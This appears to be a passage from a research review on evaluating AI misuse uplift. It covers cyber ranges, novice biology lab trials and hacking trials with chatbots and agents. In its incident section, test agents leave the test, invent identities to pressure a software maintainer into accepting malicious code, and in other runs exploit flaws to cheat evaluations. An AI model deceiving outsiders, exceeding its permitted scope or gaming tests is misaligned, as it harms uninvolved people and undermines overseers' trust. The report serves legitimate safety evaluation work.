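GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every run. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach it in any run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

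Both newer models always succeeded, so success rates can't show which was better, but time and cost can. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the $500,000 salary Google assumed when estimating the cost of past attacks, $168 would pay for about 40 minutes of a specialist's time. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and about $50 in one run.

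These costs exclude the work of choosing a real target and preparing to attack it, but they suggest that the expense would stop few attackers with unrestricted access to such a model.

### What made Zero Energy easier or harder

AISI's test network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms or remove the intruder. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, long enough that a real company might have noticed and responded. Staying hidden is a large part of real attacks, and a range can't test it properly when nobody is watching.

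Zorz explains that a fault in the network also let the models directly reach the protected systems inside, although AISI had meant them to break into outward-facing machines first. The result is therefore better evidence about what the models can do from inside a network than about whether they can get in.

Several other conditions made the attack easier. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the most recent security updates. The models also only had to obtain an administrator's credentials for the research systems, without stealing data or disrupting the company.

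Zero Energy differed from a real company in some ways that could have made the attack easier or harder. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use and which could add both protections and weaknesses. It also had no real employees to deceive and none of the old, forgotten systems that often give attackers a way in. Zorz notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

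All this makes it hard to predict how well the models would attack a particular company. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the range that the newer models always solved.

### Routes that nobody planted

AISI planted a weakness in its earlier ranges for the models to find. A designer who has planted a route knows roughly which steps the attacker should take, and can award credit for each one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes in Zero Energy that AISI had not planted.

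According to Zorz, they did this partly by forming hypotheses about the network's defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

This is a problem for any fixed attack graph. The designers of Zero Energy were specialists who had tried to leave no way in, so a graph they drew of their own network would have missed the routes the models used. A similar problem appeared in the Swedish test of MulVAL, which used human attackers. AI agents may make such omissions more common because they can search for hours at little cost.

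The head start in Zero Energy shows how a chokepoint can disappear. An unnoticed fault provided a way around the outward-facing machines. Without it, every attacker would have had to go through those machines, and a defence there would have protected everything behind them.

Analysts can still use attack graphs to compare the routes they know about. But any claim that a step is a chokepoint needs to be tested, and an AI agent could cheaply search for routes that avoid the step. Analysts could then add each new route to the graph and check whether the step is still unavoidable.

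Unplanned routes also complicate scoring. A milestone may become meaningless if the agent reaches the goal without passing it. Testers must distinguish a clever attack from one that exploits the test itself. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the simulation may show ingenuity, but the trick may be useless against a real network. Testers therefore need to read what the agent did as well as record whether it finished.

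### Capability with the safeguards off

AISI tested all three OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the test measured what the models could do if they complied, not whether the public versions would carry out the same attack. AISI says that its results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on.

Jailbreak tests measure a model's willingness to help with an attack, which AISI left out. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is the safer model by that measure, but it is much more dangerous by the results on Zero Energy, a range that it solved and GPT-5.6 Sol never could. Both results can be right, because Zero Energy measures ability rather than willingness.

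Combining the two measures takes more than multiplying the success rate on the range by the share of jailbreaks that work. An attacker may need help throughout a run that lasts many hours, so a single successful jailbreak might not be enough. Long runs also give the company more time to notice misuse and close the account. But an attacker who splits up the work, as the 2025 espionage group did, may meet few refusals. A more direct test would repeat the simulated attack with the public safeguards on and let skilled testers try to get past them.

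Tests with the safeguards off are still useful for planning, because not every attacker will face those safeguards. AISI found that two recent open-weight models had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a closed model's result on a cyber range can give defenders several months' warning of what attackers will be able to do with open-weight models they run themselves. The warning could be shorter if a closed model is stolen or someone finds a reliable jailbreak.

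AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. RAND's comparison of people and agents partly addresses that question.

### When test agents acted against real people

AISI gave some of its test agents access to the open internet because real attackers have it and an agent may need to download tools. A range without it could understate what a model can do. The risk of this access became clear on 28 July 2026, when AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system.

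AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on two ranges, in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test that affected, or could have affected, real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

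Mythos 5 acted outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI says that nobody told the agents to deceive people, and that they did so to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also went outside the test in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI had not explicitly told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Its analysis of whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people has given mixed results.

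Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It then began adding tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that Anthropic said there was no evidence that an agent had escaped from a secure environment, and that OpenAI stressed that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. AISI agreed on both points, since it had opened the internet connection and switched off the safeguards itself.

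AISI was running cyber ranges again by 10 November, when it began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. It had also studied the behaviour behind the incident, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The incident also involved a defender who could respond, which the ranges lacked. A maintainer stopped the most serious attempt by examining the code and refusing it, though AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. Testers can't safely repeat that experiment on people who have not agreed to take part. They can simulate the people, as Irregular does, or recruit real defenders to protect a closed network, which would make each run slower and more expensive.

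## Laboratory trials with novices

An AI agent can attempt a whole cyberattack alone because every step can take place on a computer. But making a biological weapon requires laboratory work, and a chatbot can only advise the person doing it. Researchers can test how much that advice helps by giving AI to only some beginners, then having all of them do harmless work that resembles part of a dangerous process.

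*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial is especially useful for comparing measures of misuse because the researchers recorded both who finished the whole sequence of tasks and how far everyone else got.

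### Eight weeks at the bench

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

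The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous content, so the trial, like AISI's runs on Zero Energy, measured how useful the AI's help was rather than how hard it was to get.

Participants were given five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

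All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet group and kept both groups from asking other people for help. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site had registered its main measure of success in advance, so it could not pick a more favorable one later.

The trial left out some difficult parts of a real pathway. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. Participants also did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

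### Four completions against five

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table also gives the results for each task. P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05.

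| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet alone | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 0.329 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.752 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 0.290 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of those without, and the P value fell to 0.025. This suggests AI may have helped, but Hong and colleagues compared the groups on four tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons. Four independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time.

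Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* treats the chance of completing the core sequence as the product of the chances of completing its tasks. Multiplying the percentages in the table gives about 2% with AI and 1% without. These figures are well below the real rates because the tasks were not independent. For example, people had to succeed with the cells before they could attempt the virus.

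AI helped most clearly with growing cells, the easiest core task. If that gain was real and carried through in full to the end of the sequence, completion would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person in a group of 77. The bottlenecks were assembling DNA and producing the virus, at which fewer than one in five people in either group succeeded.

### What nine completions can rule out

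The trial had too few successes to detect anything but a very large effect. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 people against 31. With 75 people in each group, the trial would have had a 90% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a difference that large.

The tasks were much harder than the pilot work had suggested. For example, the plan assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA, but only 18% did. The researchers calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

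The trial would probably have missed the effect if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate. By the standard sample-size formula, it would have needed about 450 people in each group, six times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%.

Two more completions would also have put the AI group ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

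The trial is still good evidence against the large effect its designers had planned for, and many experts had expected more uplift than it found. But the lack of a statistically significant difference does not rule out a smaller effect, and for a harm this severe, even a modest rise in the number of people capable of causing it could matter.

### Gains along the way

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true figure under the model, was 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have had no effect or even reduced the chance of success, but the model gave an 86% probability that it helped.

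The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also uses results from one task to inform the estimates for others, which is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with every task, but less so if it helps people grow cells and misleads them about DNA. For the core sequence, they estimated that AI made completion 1.3 times as likely, although fewer people had completed it with AI than without.

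A third analysis split four of the tasks into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting the right materials and getting a first usable result. The share of participants who reached a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps, with the exception of final success at assembling DNA. Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 in its summary, with the same exception.

The results for the 22 steps depend on one another, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. An early lead therefore tends to persist in the later counts, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Analysing each task as a whole avoids this problem and gives probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further.

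AI also seems to have saved time. Participants who had it succeeded with the cells about six days earlier on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. A real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks. Someone who gets further in that time might eventually finish, or might stay stuck at the same hard step for months.

The trial detected no increase in the number of novices who completed the work with mid-2025 AI, but it found modest gains nearly everywhere except at the end. Small gains at many steps can fail to raise the completion rate when the hardest steps stop almost everyone. As on AISI's cyber ranges, the completion rate is closer to the harm people fear, but progress on individual steps is probably better for early warning.

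### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

People in the AI group sent the models an average of 23 prompts each per day, yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that beat experts on biology tests helped novices so little. Experts write the test questions in technical language and can recognise a bad answer, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply. Participants may also have failed to use the models well; 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model to diagnose a problem. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed with the cells, so using the models more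 does not seem to have been enough.

Many readers drew the simpler conclusion that text cannot replace hands-on skill. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND tested this against the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA task because it began with a purely computational step, in which participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them before doing anything at the bench.

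In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the difficulty seemed to be the lab work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces of DNA. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four others used the right pieces with the wrong method, leaving 29 whose plan could have worked.

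| Stage of the DNA task (AI group) | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. The SecureBio and RAND researchers say "as high as" because those who planned badly might also have failed at the bench with a good plan. If the 41% held for all 60 people, and AI had given each of them a workable plan, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group without AI.

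The models often gave incorrect advice, and this was part of the barrier. The counts aren't enough to determine how large a part, because they cover only people who had AI, and people without it could make the same mistakes. Hands-on skill could also have played a substantial role, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. The improvement with poor prompts may matter as much as the avoided mistakes, because novices write poor prompts. Only another trial could measure whether better advice leads to more successes in a laboratory, but the better advice makes the 2025 result a poor guide to current models. If planning mistakes become rare, the bench work will be the main bottleneck in this task.

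### How strong a barrier is inexperience?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach, such as the feel of a delicate procedure or an expert's sense of what has gone wrong. If dangerous biology depends on it, a chatbot's written advice can give only limited help.

SecureBio's scientists think specialists rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse require only foundational skills.

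They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students, some still at school, take part each year in a competition to engineer biological systems. This shows that many people can learn the skills, but most of them had teachers, working laboratories and colleagues to copy, so it is weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret.

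The Active Site trial is more relevant because its participants had no teachers. More than half of those without AI learned to grow cells to the required standard within eight weeks, although researchers have traditionally thought of this as a skill passed on by mentors. This result supports Jia and colleagues, but only 12% of the same group produced the virus, even with a fully equipped laboratory. Novices may be able to learn individual skills even if most of them cannot complete the whole sequence.

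A simple divide between knowledge and skill also poorly explains where AI helped. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a task that depends heavily on careful handling and judging by eye. It helped least with assembling DNA, which included a step that a computer could in principle do perfectly.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They base this claim on examples, whereas the trial had a comparison group and found no detectable gain in completion. Still, paid students working fixed hours may poorly represent someone determined to cause harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, says that limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill are still significant barriers for non-experts, and describes the evidence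 from laboratory tasks as mixed. It adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, a kind of uplift that a trial with novices cannot detect.

Current evidence suggests that inexperience slows people down and stops many of them, but relying on it as a permanent safeguard is risky. Bad advice accounted for part of the apparent lack of skill in 2025, and the advice has since improved.

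### A smaller trial with an easier task

An earlier pilot had the opposite problem to Active Site's. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. None had laboratory experience. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1.

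Three of the five novices with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the intended product for three of those four and two of those three. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time.

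Experts also gave brief help to anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden some of AI's benefit. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal uplift, because most people could do it without AI. They recommend tasks that very few people can complete with the internet alone. The Active Site trial met that condition but still struggled to detect an effect, because almost nobody completed the sequence with AI either. A good task has to be too hard for novices without AI but manageable for those with it, and researchers can't be sure they have found one until they run the trial.

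Their more practical suggestion is to divide a procedure into segments that each person can attempt even after failing an earlier one. Active Site did this in part, since people could try to produce the virus without having assembled the DNA. If it had also given the right DNA pieces to everyone who chose the wrong ones, it could have measured success at the bench directly, without anyone having to reconstruct it from notebooks a year later.

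Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal significance tests make little sense for such studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to observe closely how AI helps or misleads people. In their early tests, a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. They suggest that a safeguard could target this weakness by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, though this would also affect a great many legitimate users.

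Close observation is a good way to find where AI makes a difference, as the reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts shows. But a company or government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release without stronger protections also needs an estimate of how large that difference is.

### Lessons from running the trial

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior researchers, drew several lessons from it in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, far more than a jailbreak test but comparable to leading biology benchmarks. Righetti estimates that one of these cost about $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. He thinks people who can run such a study well are scarcer than money. Four of them worked on this trial for more than a year.

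The time a trial takes is a more serious problem. AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a careful trial can take many weeks to run and much longer to prepare. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site participants were still working. The last session was in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026 and the transcript analysis followed in November, when most of the models used were well over a year old.

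Righetti does not think it is feasible to run a trial for every release, and instead proposes trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the cheaper tests used at each release still predict what people can do. The trial has already measured what novices can achieve without AI. Such comparisons need this baseline, which had been a major point of disagreement.

The proposal depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. If a trial shows that a closed model gives dangerous uplift, its developer can tighten the safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so for those models a warning six months after release may come too late. Righetti also warns that trials may understate the risk even for closed models, because participants may be slow to learn to use AI well and other developers may take months to build tools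 that make a model more useful.

For these reasons Righetti argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Filters for dangerous biological content probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that began only after a positive result would have to delay its next model or release it without properly testing its safeguards. Starting early also gives developers time to find out how often their filters block legitimate scientific questions, and to fix the filters while mistakes do less harm.

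## Trials on plans, knowledge questions and hacking tasks

A laboratory trial takes months, so researchers more often test a part of the pathway that people can attempt at a desk, such as planning an attack, answering technical questions or breaking into a practice computer. If people fail at an unavoidable step even with AI, they cannot complete the pathway for now. Success at one step shows much less, because they may still fail at a later one.

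### Attack plans on paper

Two trials from 2024 established the design of comparing people who had AI and the internet with people who had the internet alone. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model from the summer of 2023. Specialists found no significant difference in the plans' viability (P = 0.64). OpenAI gave biological tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes the gain in accuracy from GPT-4 as mild at most and not statistically significant. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

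*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate trial by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most participants had a little relevant training, which in biology meant they had passed at least one college course but had not finished a degree. The researchers gave each person a scenario and asked for a plan covering the rest of the pathway. Specialists who did not know which plans involved AI then graded every stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

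One group planned without AI and another planned with it from the start. A third planned without AI, then revised the plan with AI on a second day. This let Gupta and colleagues separate AI's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one. But nobody used a second day to revise a plan on their own, so some of the third group's improvement could have come from the extra day to think.

The AI-assisted plans sometimes contained instructions that graders considered as good as an expert's. Yet the study confirmed material uplift, a statistically significant gain large enough to matter, only for radiological weapons. Good instructions therefore did not reliably indicate that people had produced better plans. Grading only the model's answers would not have shown this.

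### Biology questions on a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found much clearer gains. They gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from the first half of 2025.

The main result is that novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a three- to fourfold increase. This is a large gain, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

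Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. On practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. However, the comparison favored the novices, who could spend up to 90 minutes on each of these problems, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

The sample was also small for most of the task sets. Ten of the 57 participants did all the work on six of the eight sets, switching between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who could program, typically did one long task each.

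The task most like a pathway was a virology design problem with six parts to complete in order. AI gave no advantage to novices, who scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given all participants the key paper, so nobody had to search for it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests. The result is too weak to show that AI can't help with a sequence of tasks, but it suggests that much of AI's help elsewhere may have come from finding the right information.

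The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. There were exceptions, such as a set of very hard academic questions on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Still, people who deferred more to the models generally did better. A trial can therefore understate how much a model would help someone who copies its answers.

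The models had their normal safeguards, but 89.6% of users gave no sign of having trouble getting past them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. A lack of complaints is weak evidence for this, especially since many of the questions concerned laboratory problems that a legitimate scientist might ask about. Still, the result shows that a high refusal rate on openly harmful requests is a poor guide to whether a model will help with individual technical steps.

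Active Site gave its participants models of the same generation and detected no increase in the number who finished the laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests from the two results that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is plausible, although the trials also differed in their tasks and participants. Better answers should matter most to people who mainly lack knowledge.

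### Biologists planning with Claude

Anthropic has tested people who already have much of that knowledge. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a safety report that accompanies the model) describes a trial in which biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus from synthetic DNA. The biologists had doctorates but no experience of weapons or defence work. Twelve used a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards, and six had only the internet.

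Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols from participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for a group of ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview protocols were also significantly better than those of the internet group. Five protocols that Mythos Preview wrote as an agent, without a biologist, averaged 4.0.

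But the best protocol written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures, and one is enough to ruin the procedure. So although the average fell from 6.6 to 4.3, none of the protocols written with the model would have worked as written. The improvement is still a reason for concern, because a person could find and correct some of the mistakes and a later model might make fewer. Anthropic had set its threshold for notable performance at an average below 1.8. It also notes that even an expert would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

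Small groups make comparisons between models uncertain. Ten people who used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the group that used its successor, Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but the difference could also be due to chance or to the conditions. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged no plan both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. They judged the results similar to those with earlier models. Anthropic describes no comparison group for this trial, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed.

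Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a similar exercise with five teams of three, and again every plan had critical gaps. A defensive task produced the more worrying result. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, designed ways to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours.

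Anthropic took this to mean that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, the ranking could easily be due to chance. No specialists or generalists did the task without AI, so the exercise also couldn't show how large the advantage had been. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Together, the two exercises are reasonable evidence that a generalist with AI can come close to a specialist at planning.

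### People with chatbots

A hacking trial can include every step inside the target network, whereas planning is only one stage of a biological attack. AISI commissioned RAND to run a hacking trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which a randomly chosen half of the participants had access to leading chatbots of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical training. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading up to a successful attack.

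The differences in completion rates with and without AI were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

An 18-point rise would be important if it were real, but a trial of this size could easily fail to confirm it. For example, 8 successes in one group of 40 and 15 in another group of the same size would give a P value of about 0.08. On the harder chains, as in Active Site's trial, there were almost no successes in either group, so researchers could detect only a very large effect.

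Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people enough skill or motivation to get started but to help less with later tasks. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed.

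Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the whole AI group, had to follow up three or more times. Refusals therefore slowed some people down, but the trial had no group using unguarded models, so it couldn't measure how many attacks the refusals prevented.

### The same challenges with an agent

In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had had eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions with no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

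The human trial correctly measured how much 2025 chatbots helped people, but by the time RAND published it on 28 May, its main result was no longer a good guide to what a person could achieve with AI.

The rerun changed both the models and how they were used, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each. A trial that gave some novices a 2026 chatbot and others a 2026 agent could separate the two effects.

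Sperisen and colleagues also ran the agent themselves. They infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same, which is likely given how little guidance they provided, but no novices took part. One attempt didn't start from scratch, because the model saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target system. Real attackers could benefit in the same way when a victim has only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

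The change still looks large despite these weaknesses. Agents solved in an hour what almost nobody had managed in a day's work. But the systems they attacked had no active defenders. The researchers conclude, as AISI did about its cyber ranges, that future tests need people or software that can notice an attack and respond.

### What a chatbot trial misses

A person hacking with a chatbot must decide what to ask, carry out the advice, report any error accurately, recognise when the advice is wrong and keep going. They can fail at any of these steps. An agent may avoid these failures because it can issue a command, read the result and try something else by itself.

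Suppose an attack has ten steps, the AI's advice is right 95% of the time at each one, and the person carries out good advice correctly 90% of the time. If any mistake ends the attack, the person's chance of success is (0.95 × 0.90)^10, or about 21%. An AI agent that carries out the steps itself, and gets each one right 95% of the time, has a chance of 0.95^10, or about 60%. Even with perfect advice, the person's chance would be only about 35%.

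A skilled person may do better than this by catching the AI's mistakes, so the arithmetic is most relevant to novices. The biology results suggest the same. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models often outperformed the novices who used them, and Mythos Preview wrote virus protocols about as well without a biologist as with one.

In a laboratory, somebody still has to handle the cells, so a trial of people following a model's advice tests something close to the real situation. If an agent can do the whole task on a computer network, the same design may mostly measure how well people pass messages between the AI and the machine. The user may then need very little skill, so testers should measure what the agent can do alone and how much a novice must know to start and direct it, rather than how much the AI adds to the user's skill.

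### How the designs compare

These trials differ in several ways that affect their results.

| Trial | Sample | Compared with | Safeguards | Outcome | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack plans, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet alone | On | Viability of the plan | Summer 2023 |
| Biological threat tasks, 2024 | 100 people | Internet alone | Reduced | Accuracy and completeness | GPT-4 |
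| Biology questions, 2026 | 57 novices | Internet alone | On | Correct answers | Mainly early to mid-2025 |
| Virus protocol, 2026 | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 6 without AI | Internet alone | Off | Critical failures | Mythos Preview, tested by its developer |
| Hacking with chatbots, 2026 | 157 people | No AI | On | Completed attacks | 2025 |
| Hacking with an agent, 2026 | No participants | Results of the earlier trial | On | Solved challenges | Early 2026 |

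The clearest gains came on knowledge questions, where a person could get credit for a single right answer. Trials that required a complete attack or a workable protocol found little or no gain in final success, except for a later RAND trial that used an agent instead of people.

Safeguards also affect the results. RAND's participants lost time to refusals, while Anthropic's used a model without safeguards. So RAND's weak result and Anthropic's stronger one are not directly comparable, even apart from the difference between hacking and biology.

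The choice of baseline matters just as much. Anthropic says it measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. This comparison measures the total danger AI has added, but not how much a company could prevent by withholding one model.

A comparison group without any AI is also becoming less realistic, because ordinary web searches now include AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their comparison group to avoid these summaries.

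### Novices or experts?

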